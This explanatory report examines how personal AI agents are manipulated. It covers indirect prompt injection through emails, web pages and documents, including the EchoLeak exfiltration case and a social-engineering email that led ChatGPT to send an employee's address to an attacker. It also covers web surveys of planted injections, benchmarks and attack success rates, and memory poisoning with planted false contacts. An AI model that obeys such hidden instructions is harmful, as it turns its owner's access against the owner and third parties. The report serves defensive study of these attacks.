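# Manipulation and misuse of personal AI agents, and how it is detected

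## What a personal agent is made of and who can influence it

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person through that person's accounts, apps or devices. It can read the person's mail, browse the web, remember things between sessions, buy goods and send messages. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, uses a coworker's email to show how an agent differs from a chatbot, which only gives answers. The chatbot helps word a reply, while the agent can in theory receive the message, work out an answer and send it.

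These abilities create two risks. Outsiders can manipulate an agent into working against the person it serves, and that person can use the agent to harm or deceive someone else. How either happens depends on the agent's parts and on who can give it text to read. An agent's *owner* is the person it works for, who sets its permissions. The *provider* is the company that supplies the model or runs the service.

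OpenClaw is an open-source program that people install on their own machine and connect to a language model. It is popular with developers, but Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) noted in September that agents like it had "yet to catch on widely". Meta aimed for a wide audience with Muse, which it launched that same week for adults in the United States, who message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Three weeks later OpenAI unveiled dots, agents built into ChatGPT that their owners can also reach through Slack or Microsoft Teams. Their jobs include scheduling meetings and arranging travel, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* (2026). Muse and the dots run in the provider's cloud, whereas an OpenClaw owner chooses where the program runs.

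### The parts, followed through one dinner

Suppose an owner writes to an agent: move Thursday's dinner with Priya to next week.

The core of a personal agent is the **model**, a large language model that takes in text and computes a continuation. Muse uses Meta's Muse Spark; dots use GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). The model only produces text, so the software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this loop as gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. The dinner will take perhaps a dozen turns of the loop.

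At each turn, the model works from its context, the **text the harness gives it**, and has no other information about the owner. For the dinner request, the context begins with the provider's standing instructions and a profile of the agent, followed by a list of available tools, some stored facts about the owner, the recent conversation and the request itself. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of OpenClaw in daily use, includes the persona, the role definition and similar framing instructions in the profile. The harness adds every later result to the same text.

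**Tools** are commands a model can call by writing a request in a set format. The model requests Thursday's calendar entry, and the harness fetches it and adds its title, time, location and notes to the context. The model then searches the mail, finds a message in which Priya says Wednesday suits her, and opens the restaurant's booking page in a browser. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* reports that Muse has a browser, a file system and a terminal for such work. A dot has a virtual Linux computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins. An October entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describes a pair of plugins that let ChatGPT search a person's iCloud mail and update calendar events, which is most of what this errand needs.

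**Stored memory** outlasts the session. If the owner mentioned once in spring that Priya does not eat meat, the agent might remember this and check the new menu without being asked. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives a similar example, in which Muse recalls friends' dietary restrictions before it sends out dinner invitations. OpenAI describes memory as letting later conversations "start from shared context rather than from scratch". A memory is text that the harness saves and later puts back into the context, so a false entry can do damage long after somebody plants it.

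Priya takes a day to reply, and **scheduled wake-ups** let the agent start again without the owner. Muse keeps working after its owner closes the app. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, ChatGPT's scheduled tasks can run once, repeat on a schedule or after an event, or watch for changes. In one of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT updates a presentation when feedback arrives by email. If Priya's reply triggers the next run, someone other than the owner has chosen when the agent works and the first new thing it reads, possibly while the owner is asleep.

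**Permissions** determine which tools the agent may use and when it must stop and ask. A new dot can access only its own computer and asks for more access as tasks require it. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, found these requests well paced and was soon comfortable granting more. Muse's owners choose whether it may only read their mail or also send from their account, and it checks with them before it sends an email or buys something. Muse can therefore look up the calendar without asking, but it needs the owner's approval to message Priya. If the restaurant requires a deposit, Muse can pay with a single-use card number that keeps the real one hidden. These permissions don't limit what an ability is used for, so an agent that can write to Priya about Wednesday can also write to anyone about anything unless another check stops it.

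### Who can reach the agent

By the time the agent has moved the dinner, its context contains text from the provider, the owner, Priya, the restaurant and the calendar plugin's developer. Only the provider and the owner have any authority over the agent.

The owner has the widest control in daily use, through instructions, permissions, memory and the power to disconnect a service. But owners watch very little of the work as it happens. They see approval requests, final reports and, in Muse's case, an audit trail they can open. The provider has more fundamental control because it trains the model, writes the standing instructions and can change either for every customer at once. If it also runs the computer the agent uses, it may have access to the data there. Meta has promised a later version of Muse whose contents are encrypted with a key that only the owner holds, "so not even Meta can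 access it", which implies that the present version does not prevent Meta from accessing them. OpenClaw's owners can keep their files on their own hardware, but if they use a cloud model, the company that runs it still receives the context.

A *non-owner* is anyone who can send the agent messages but has no authority over it. Priya is one, and so is a stranger who guesses an email address. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Taglicht and colleagues studied agents in a live laboratory. The agents had files and persistent memory, as well as email accounts and access to the group-chat service Discord, so many people besides an owner could send them messages. A non-owner cannot alter the permissions but can place a message in the same context as the owner's request.

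People who write content have a wider reach and don't need to contact the agent. Anyone who writes a web page, shared document, review or calendar invitation may end up supplying text to it. They seldom control the whole page. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), which tests web agents on replicas of six sites including Gmail, Amazon and Google Calendar, assumes that attackers can usually fill in only the fields open to ordinary users. In its example, the hostile text is in the location field of a calendar event, and the agent reads it when the user asks for the event's details. The dinner example involved the same kind of field.

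Sellers are content authors with a stake in the outcome. The restaurant controls the page where the agent compares times, and perhaps the form it uses to pay. *Add-ons* are skills, connectors, tool servers and browser extensions that give an agent abilities or share its environment. Their makers supply both a description of the tool, which the model reads, and code that runs when the model calls it. Depending on the installation, that code may reach the owner's files or logins.

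The last group is the people whom the agent's actions affect. Priya gets whatever the agent sends. The owner's inbox holds years of messages from friends, colleagues and relatives, none of whom agreed to let an agent read them. These people have no settings to change and usually have no way of knowing that an agent is involved.

One party can fill several of these roles. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) therefore sorts threats by the boundary that information or authority crosses: between human and agent, agent and agent, agent and tool or service, or agent and environment. It also includes interfaces for infrastructure, supply chain and governance. A restaurant is part of the environment when the agent reads its web page. If the restaurant uses its own agent to take bookings, information crosses the boundary between two agents instead, and defences that suit a web page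 may not suit a negotiation.

### Why outside text can work as an instruction

Software converts a model's entire context into one sequence of tokens, short pieces of text that the model handles as numbers, and the model computes the next token from that whole sequence. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe the owner's request and an attacker's text as "the same kind of tokens". The harness inserts markers to show which text came from the provider, the owner or a tool, but those markers are also tokens. The model gives them weight because it was trained to, and nothing in the computation itself stops a sentence in an email from steering the next action as the owner's sentence would.

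The slides compare this to SQL injection, an older class of software flaw in which a website treats what a visitor typed into a form as a command to its database. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's data separately, so that the database never reads the data as code. Language models have no separate channel for data. OpenAI trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones, in research it calls the instruction hierarchy, but OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes robustness to prompt injection as "a hard, open problem".

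Ordinary errands make the problem worse because they can require the agent to follow outside instructions. Say the restaurant's page asks guests who want to change a booking to reply with the new date and party size. An agent that ignored every outside instruction could not move the dinner. An instruction is an attack if the owner would not want the agent to carry it out, but the agent often can't tell this from the wording alone. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) likewise argues that for filters that screen incoming text, detecting a well-made attack becomes as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context needed to judge it.

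Such attacks are called *prompt injection*. OpenAI defines it as placing instructions in external content to make a model do "something the user did not ask for". If the attack succeeds and the agent uses its owner's access to pursue the outsider's aim, the result is a hijacking.

A *jailbreak* is different from prompt injection, although the press often confuses them. In the documentation for its Prompt Guard filter, Meta defines jailbreaks as malicious instructions meant to override the safety and security features built into a model. Typically the user writes them to get something the provider's rules forbid, such as help harassing a former partner, and a third person may be the victim. In prompt injection the victim is the agent's owner, and the attacker may want an ordinary action, such as forwarding a file, accepting an invitation or choosing a certain listing. Training a model to refuse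 dangerous requests does little against such attacks, because whether forwarding a file is dangerous depends on who asked for it.

Jailbreaks and prompt injection can overlap. An outsider can hide a jailbreak in a document that the agent reads. Meta's definition of prompt injection is also broader than OpenAI's, covering untrusted text from users as well as third parties, which makes it less clear whether the attacker is the user or someone else. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says that an earlier version of the model than the one Muse launched with was susceptible to both jailbreaks and prompt injection when it worked as an agent.

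An attack needs both a source and a sink to do serious harm, terms OpenAI has borrowed from security engineering and applied to agents. A *source* is a way for an outsider to influence the agent, and a *sink* is an action that becomes dangerous under that influence, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool. In the dinner errand, the restaurant's page is a possible source and the outgoing message is a possible sink. Without a sink, a manipulated agent can do little worse than give its owner bad advice, though that may still cost the owner money. Removing the source keeps outsiders from influencing the agent, but it can still make mistakes. The UT Austin slides also count accidents, such as a stale file, as sources. OpenAI reports that the attacks it sees developed against ChatGPT mostly try to persuade the assistant to take private information from a conversation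 and pass it to an outsider.

An inbox is both a source and a sink, because strangers' text comes in through it and the owner's secrets can go out. This may explain why Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (2026) that he would love the help but does not trust Muse, dots or their commercial rivals with his email, banking details or health records. Withholding that access removes the most dangerous openings for attackers, but it also rules out the errands people want a personal agent for, such as the dinner with Priya.

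### A map of the places where outsiders can act

Prompt injection is only one way to influence an agent. *AI Agent Traps*, a March 2026 paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a wider framework. It defines an agent trap as content engineered to misdirect or exploit agents that come across it in a web page or other digital resource. The paper sorts these traps into six categories by the part of the agent's operation they target.

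| Category | Target | What the outsider does |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Places commands where software reads them and people do not see them |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slants wording and framing so that the agent reaches the wanted conclusion, without overt commands |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | Plants false or delayed-effect material in the stores an agent consults later |
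| Behavioural control | Action | Gives explicit commands that make the agent misuse its access, for example to send out private data |
| Systemic | Many agents together | Spreads signals that set off harmful reactions across many agents at once |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | Uses the agent's output to mislead or wear down the person who supervises it |

A few months earlier, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) used "trap" more narrowly, to mean jailbreaking text in shared resources such as web pages and databases, which an agent retrieves and treats as trustworthy. The larger framework adds, among other things, semantic manipulation, which matters most for shopping and research. For example, a restaurant might call itself "the area's standard choice for business dinners" on every page. The phrase contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for commands would miss it, but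 it may still tilt the agent's recommendation. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that the categories also overlap, since one attack can hide a command from human eyes and use it to send out data.

The evidence behind the six rows is uneven. Franklin and colleagues consider certain content injection and behavioural control traps better understood, and describe the systemic and human-in-the-loop categories as "a more theoretical attack surface" that they expect to emerge as agents become common. Franklin made a stronger claim in a post quoted by The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, where he wrote that every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks. Both statements can be true, since a laboratory demonstration doesn't show that an attack would work in a real crime, but the paper's wording is the safer guide to how much anyone knows about the last two rows.

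The map has gaps when applied to personal agents. It is organized around content, so it has no natural place for a browser extension whose code interferes with the agent directly. It also doesn't cover owners who set out to misuse their own agents, because they don't need a trap.

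## Instructions hidden in emails, web pages and documents

*Indirect* prompt injection reaches an agent through content it reads while working, and is the main danger for someone whose agent reads mail and web pages. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI tests its models against both this and *direct* prompt injection, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as the provider's. The company publishes the results for both in its system cards, the safety reports that AI companies release with new models.

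An indirect attack has four steps. An outsider hides instructions in an email, a web page or a document. Later, perhaps after weeks, the owner asks the agent for something ordinary, such as a summary of the week's mail. The agent reads the outsider's instructions along with everything else it collects for the task. It then follows them using the owner's access, for instance by sending out a private file. The outsider needs no password, and the owner has done nothing careless. The agent can still write a good summary, so the owner may never learn that the file was sent.

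Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that such an attack may work without any direct input from the user. For example, an email that triggers the agent can be enough.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a workplace assistant that answers employees' questions from their emails and other work data. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the data the employee is allowed to see and adds relevant passages to the model's context before the model writes an answer. In January 2025, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, told Microsoft that a single email could cause this search to leak data, a flaw the team named EchoLeak. Microsoft finished its fix in May and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

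The attack began with an email from outside the company, which only had to arrive. When the employee later asked Copilot about a subject the email seemed to cover, the search could add the email's text to the model's context alongside confidential material. The model then followed the instructions in the email. According to Willison (2025), a programmer who has long tracked such attacks, the model put private information into a web address on a server that the attacker controlled. Any request for such an address sends the data to the attacker, because the server logs the requests it receives.

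In Willison's brief account, the data leaves when someone clicks the link. Aim Labs made the stronger claim that the flaw was "zero-click", meaning that the theft did not rely on any specific action by the user. The victim still had to be using Copilot but did not have to open or click anything, so the standard advice about strange links and attachments would not have helped.

Copilot's permission system worked as designed but did not stop the attack. It checks whether an employee may see a document, and this employee could see all of them. It had no rule about which texts in the context could influence what Copilot did with the others. Aim Labs called this a scope violation and argued, in a passage quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. A stranger could not open the finance folder directly,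 but the stranger's email could make Copilot use the employee's access to it.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, scoring the potential severity of an attack at 9.3 out of 10. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. EchoLeak is therefore strong evidence that indirect injection could work against a widely sold product, but it is not a case of actual theft. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own systems, so customers did not have to install anything.

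The repair closed one route for a familiar kind of attack. Willison had seen similar leaks in a dozen products and traces them to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. An agent that can read and send email has all three.

Later products had the same weakness. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Security researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could manipulate the agent, according to Fortune (2025). Brave, which has a commercial interest because it makes a competing browser, warned that all AI-powered browsers were vulnerable to such attacks. OpenAI largely agreed, writing in December that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and comparing it to scams on the web. Gavish, who works on security for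 Google's generative AI, has likewise written that it is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

### From blunt commands to social engineering

Early indirect injections could be as simple as a direct instruction added to a Wikipedia article, which a model reading the article would often follow. OpenAI says this happened because the models' training had not included hostile text of that kind. Newer models are harder to fool, so attackers have borrowed from social engineering, which means tricking people into doing something harmful by giving them a believable reason.

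In March 2026 OpenAI described an attack from the previous year that outside security researchers had reported to it. The attack was an email written like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring. It listed a few tasks, some of them routine office work, and one was to find an employee's name and address in the inbox. Further down, the attacker claimed that the assistant was already authorized to submit those details to what looked like a compliance system, at an address the attacker had chosen.

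In the test, the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about the company's process for new employees. The attack worked 50% of the time.

The email suited the request unusually well, and might have fooled a new human assistant too. The user wanted information about new employees, and the email was about staff records and seemed to come from inside the company. Nothing in it openly contradicted the user's wishes. It also invented an authorization to send personal data, which answered an objection the model might otherwise have raised.

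The 50% figure comes from one email and one request, and OpenAI does not say how many trials it ran. The request also helped the attacker, because it told the agent to check every source. A user who asked for the day's three most urgent messages might have been safer. Still, the result shows that a persuasive email could defeat a leading commercial agent about half the time when the user's request fitted the email's story. The leaked address would have belonged to the employee, who had not asked the agent for anything.

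OpenAI says that most attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model's safety training leads it to refuse. For the rest, it relies on a check called Safe Url, which looks for information from the conversation that is about to be sent to an outsider. Well-disguised attacks are also hard for email filters to catch, and it is hard to measure how common they are on the open web.

### What people have found outside the laboratory

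Two surveys published in 2026 looked for injections on ordinary web pages. Both used Common Crawl, a public archive of regular snapshots of billions of pages.

Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, processed about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, drawn from earlier research and variations on its wording. Many of the 27,860 matches were tutorials, documentation or news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers checked the matches by grouping and manual review. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, brought the total to about 15,300.

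Much of the web's prompt injection comes from website owners trying to annoy or repel AI systems they did not invite, and most of the injections found were not attempts at theft. Site operators had placed 81% of the Common Crawl injections themselves. More than half of those were in HTTP headers, which a server sends along with a page but visitors never see. The most common template told the model to return random numbers, and another told it to write a story. Across the whole collection, roughly 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content, roughly 3,000 to reveal that a visitor was a bot, and about 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation.

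Injections from outsiders were rarer. Comments, forum posts and similar contributions accounted for only 220 of the injections, across 81 sites. Another 2,124 were in material such as job advertisements, which outside contributors write and a platform hosts. These cases more closely resemble an attack on an agent through a site that the agent's owner trusts.

The researchers also tested whether the injections worked, running 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarized web pages in four formats. The highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models given the page as plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Converting a page to plain text removes the clues that a sentence came from a hidden comment or a header, so the model is less likely to treat it as untrusted. The way a harness prepares a page can therefore change the risk even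 with the same model and attack.

Google published its own survey in April 2026. Its threat researchers searched several Common Crawl snapshots for known phrases, used the company's Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of what they found was pranks, attempts to promote a business, or efforts to guide or deter AI readers. One site tried to lure AI systems to a page of text that never finished loading. The researchers also found a small number of attempts to steal data, one of which they judged to be an experiment by the site's author. Several sites had commands meant to delete every file on a user's machine, but Google thought these were unlikely to succeed.

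Google did not see significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025, and it concluded that attackers had not yet adopted them at scale. It found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, but the post gives no absolute numbers, so it's hard to judge how significant the increase is. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to cut their costs.

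The security company Forcepoint released a report the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered both and described the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps. That is strong wording for Google's findings, which were mostly pranks and marketing. Forcepoint sells protection against attacks, and so does Palo Alto Networks, whose research group Unit 42 has also reported web-based injections. Their examples may be genuine, but a vendor's count of suspicious pages depends heavily on what it chooses to include. In the Khodayari and Acharya study, more than half of the Common Crawl matches were ruled out on inspection.

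The surveys may also miss the attacks that matter most. Both began with a search for known phrases, which an attacker who writes like a colleague doesn't need. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, as Google points out, and it cannot reach private inboxes or shared documents. The surveys are therefore best at finding crude attacks in public places, unlike the 2025 email to ChatGPT, which was subtle and private.

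A crawl can show that somebody wrote hostile text, but it can't show that an agent obeyed it or that anyone was harmed. Evidence of harm would have to come from a victim or from a provider's records of what its agents did. OpenAI, one such provider, has said that attacks on ChatGPT fail in most of the cases it knows of. That implies some succeed, but OpenAI gives no number, and the cases include attacks that researchers developed as tests. On this evidence, attempts can be found by the thousand, but the clearest successes are demonstrations by researchers.

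### How a test measures hijacking

Because crimes are hard to observe, most figures on how often agents are fooled come from simulations. AgentDojo, an influential example that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, simulates four environments: an office with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel service and a bank. The agent gets an ordinary job, such as paying a bill that arrived as a file, and the testers plant an attacker's instruction in something the agent has to read for that job. The instruction might be to transfer money to a different account.

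After each run, a program checks the simulated world to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether money reached the attacker. This is more reliable than reading the agent's final message, since an agent could write a reassuring answer after making the wrong transfer. AgentDojo combines 97 user tasks with a set of attacker goals to produce 629 security tests.

AgentDojo's main result is the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The benchmark also measures how many of the user's tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack. This second measurement is needed because an agent could get a perfect security score by refusing to open any email.

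A high score can reflect weak attacks as much as a strong model. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used AgentDojo to test an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The institute then worked with testers at its British counterpart to write new attacks for the same model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long obsolete and neither number describes a current agent, but the jump is a reason to be suspicious of good results against old attacks.

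Developers now use AI to find stronger attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. It learned through self-play, in which the attacker and the defending models improve by competing against each other. GPT-Red found a successful attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI built it partly because the commonly used tests had become too easy for its latest models.

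The Decoder describes a more practical trial, in which GPT-Red manipulated an AI-powered vending machine at OpenAI's office, changing prices and cancelling other customers' orders. An agent that runs a vending machine has some of the same powers as an agent that shops for its owner.

### What recent models score

OpenAI added results from GPT-Red's attacks to the GPT-5.6 system card on 3 August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks. Indirect attacks succeeded much more often, and most often against Sol: 3.77% of the time, compared with 3.32% for the cheaper Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the fastest of the three.

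On 7 October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The indirect figure is somewhat better than GPT-5.6 Sol's, if the two sets of attacks were equally hard. OpenAI's dots run on GPT-6 Astra, a different model of the same generation, so Sol's result is only a rough guide to how well the dots resist attacks.

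Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports results from an outside benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which measures whether an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 beat that result a month later. The Decoder gives attackers' success rates as 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

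Opus 5 also allowed no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. That is too little evidence to suggest, as The Decoder's headline did, that Anthropic may have solved the problem for browsers. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent encounters, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as about 2.3%, by the usual 95% standard. Attackers also don't choose situations at random, and attacks on the same model still occasionally succeeded in Gray Swan's benchmark.

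| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks | about 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Indirect attacks | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Indirect attacks | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct attacks | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.8% |
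| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

The table covers models from the summer and early autumn. Scores have been changing quickly, and both companies have released newer models since. Anthropic's September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports another improvement on the outside benchmark, and Anthropic calls the model its most robust to date on that test. Anthropic published *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

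### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

A success rate of 1% sounds reassuring until one asks how often the attacker can try. Sending another email costs almost nothing.

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If an attacker makes *n* independent attempts, the chance that every one of them fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

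1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a 1% success rate, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The next table gives the result for other cases, including GPT-6 Sol's 2.87%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 2.87% | 25% | 95% | over 99.9% |

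Making a model ten times less likely to follow hidden instructions greatly reduces the risk from an attacker who tries only a few times, but an attacker who can make ten times as many attempts will succeed about as often as before.

The formula holds only if the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, and real attempts often aren't. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, which was tested without Anthropic's additional safeguards. A single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time. The formula would then give an 86% chance of at least one success after ten attempts and near certainty after 200, but the measured rate after 200 was just under 80%. Attacks probably succeeded easily in some scenarios and almost never in others, however often they were repeated.

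An attacker who learns from each failure and rewrites the text can also succeed more often than the formula predicts, because *p* rises over successive attempts. Anthropic tests its browser agent against roughly this type of attacker, which tries and combines many techniques already known to work.

If someone sends the same email to 100,000 agents, a 1% success rate would yield 1,000 successes on average, whether or not the results are independent. But agents that run on the same model share its weaknesses, so one email might fool nearly all of them and another almost none, even if the average is 1%.

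### Why the figures are hard to compare

OpenAI's 3.77% attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is an average over attack attempts, while Anthropic's 2.0% for Opus 5 allows the attacker 15 tries. If attempts against Sol were independent, an attacker with 15 tries would have about a 44% chance of success. Even that figure can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%, because OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks and Anthropic used Gray Swan's, and the results don't show how either model would do on the other's test.

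The companies also divide up their results differently. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported rates for four types of agent. OpenAI's system card for the earlier GPT-5.2 gave scores on named tests but did not break them down by type of agent or show how the rates changed with repeated attempts. The type matters to an owner because a browser agent is exposed to the many possible sources of hidden instructions that Anthropic lists, including advertisements and embedded documents, and has more ways to do damage than an agent that only summarizes mail.

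An agent's security also depends on the safeguards around the model. A test of the model alone will miss these, including a confirmation screen that would have stopped a transfer. Testing the finished product may overstate how safe the same model is in another harness, because an OpenClaw owner who connects a high-scoring model does not automatically get the protections that the model's developer tested.

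Small gaps between models mean little. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 differ by 0.2 percentage points on Gray Swan's benchmark, although they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, says the same is true of their successors. The most useful comparisons are between models that faced the same attacks under the same rules, such as Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The attack success rate fell by more than half between those two, which is good evidence of progress.

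These rates also all assume that an attack has reached the agent. TechRepublic makes this point about OpenAI's percentages, which don't measure the probability of a breach in actual use. An agent that reads 1,000 random pages from Khodayari and Acharya's crawl has about a 0.8% chance of encountering any of the injections they found, most of which are harmless. But anyone who knows the owner's email address can send the agent an attack directly, and for an owner targeted this way, the chance of exposure is close to 100%.

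## False facts and instructions planted in an agent's memory

*Memory poisoning* means planting false facts or standing instructions in what an agent stores between sessions. An email with hidden instructions can normally hijack an agent only while the agent is reading it. But if the agent saves those instructions to its long-term memory, they can take effect weeks later, even if the owner has since deleted the email.

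*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gives a simple example. An attacker sends an email that contains no command and only says that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address as it would any contact detail. Later the owner makes an ordinary request to write to that colleague, and the agent sends the message to the attacker.

### How an agent writes and reads its memory

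Something has to trigger a write. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four triggers:

- **An instruction to remember something.** It should come from the owner, but an agent may also obey one in a web page.
- **A standing rule.** Many developers tell the agent to save whatever seems relevant or important, so anything it reads can lead to a write.
- **A lack of space.** When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, or when a session ends, the model summarizes it and the harness saves the summary.
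- **A completed task.** Some agents turn the steps they have just taken into a reusable procedure, called a skill, and follow it the next time a similar task comes up.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assistants such as ChatGPT, in which the model itself calls a tool to save memories, from systems such as Mem0, in which a separate program reads the conversation and picks out facts to save. The saved entry may be the full text of an email, a summary or a single sentence.

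An entry has no effect until the harness puts it back into the model's context. ChatGPT includes every saved memory each time, according to Pulipaka and colleagues, but a system with a large store has to select entries. Software often converts each entry and the owner's new request into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the entries closest to the request. Other systems have a second model choose. Either way, a request about dinner with Priya brings back the note that she doesn't eat meat, and it would also bring back a false note about her.

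An attack therefore has to get through three stages, and its overall chance of success is

P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(used, if retrieved)

Pulipaka and colleagues measured how often agents saved, retrieved and were influenced by planted entries meant to change what they do. With GPT-5.5, one attack text got its entry saved 79% of the time. When the owner later made a related request, the saved entry was retrieved in 98.7% of cases and influenced the agent in 83.3% of those, so the whole attack succeeded 65% of the time. It succeeded only 2% of the time when the request was unrelated. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack succeeded 3% of the time even with related requests, because the model saved only three of the 100 entries. All three were later retrieved and influenced the agent, which suggests that Sonnet resisted the attack by rarely saving planted entries, but three cases are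 too few to show how it treats them once they are saved.

### Why a planted entry lasts and looks like the owner's own

An agent can save the owner's remark about Priya's diet and a stranger's email about Priya's address in the same store, each as one short sentence. Most agents keep no reliable record of where an entry came from. Dash and colleagues point out that agents then treat retrieved entries as trusted knowledge, even though the text came from outside. This helps attackers, because a saved "preference" already looks like the owner's wish, whereas an attacker who sends an instruction by email has to convince the model that the owner would approve.

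Planted entries can also multiply. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one piece of text early in a long series of tasks and tracked it in five open-source memory systems. When an agent acted on the planted entry, it sometimes saved a record of what it had done, which became another entry with the same instruction. In one system, A-MEM, such copies appeared in about 40% of the later sessions in which the agent retrieved any planted material. An owner who deletes the original entry may leave the copies behind.

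In a system called Letta, the planted text still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. In the other four systems, its influence faded. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, Letta's rate fell to zero, and the highest rate in any system was 5.3% of later tasks, in Memora. But 45% of the Memora runs still included at least one task in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Tests that begin with an empty memory probably exaggerate the danger to someone who has used an agent for a year, though they may be about right for a new user.

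### Two tests of poisoning through ordinary input

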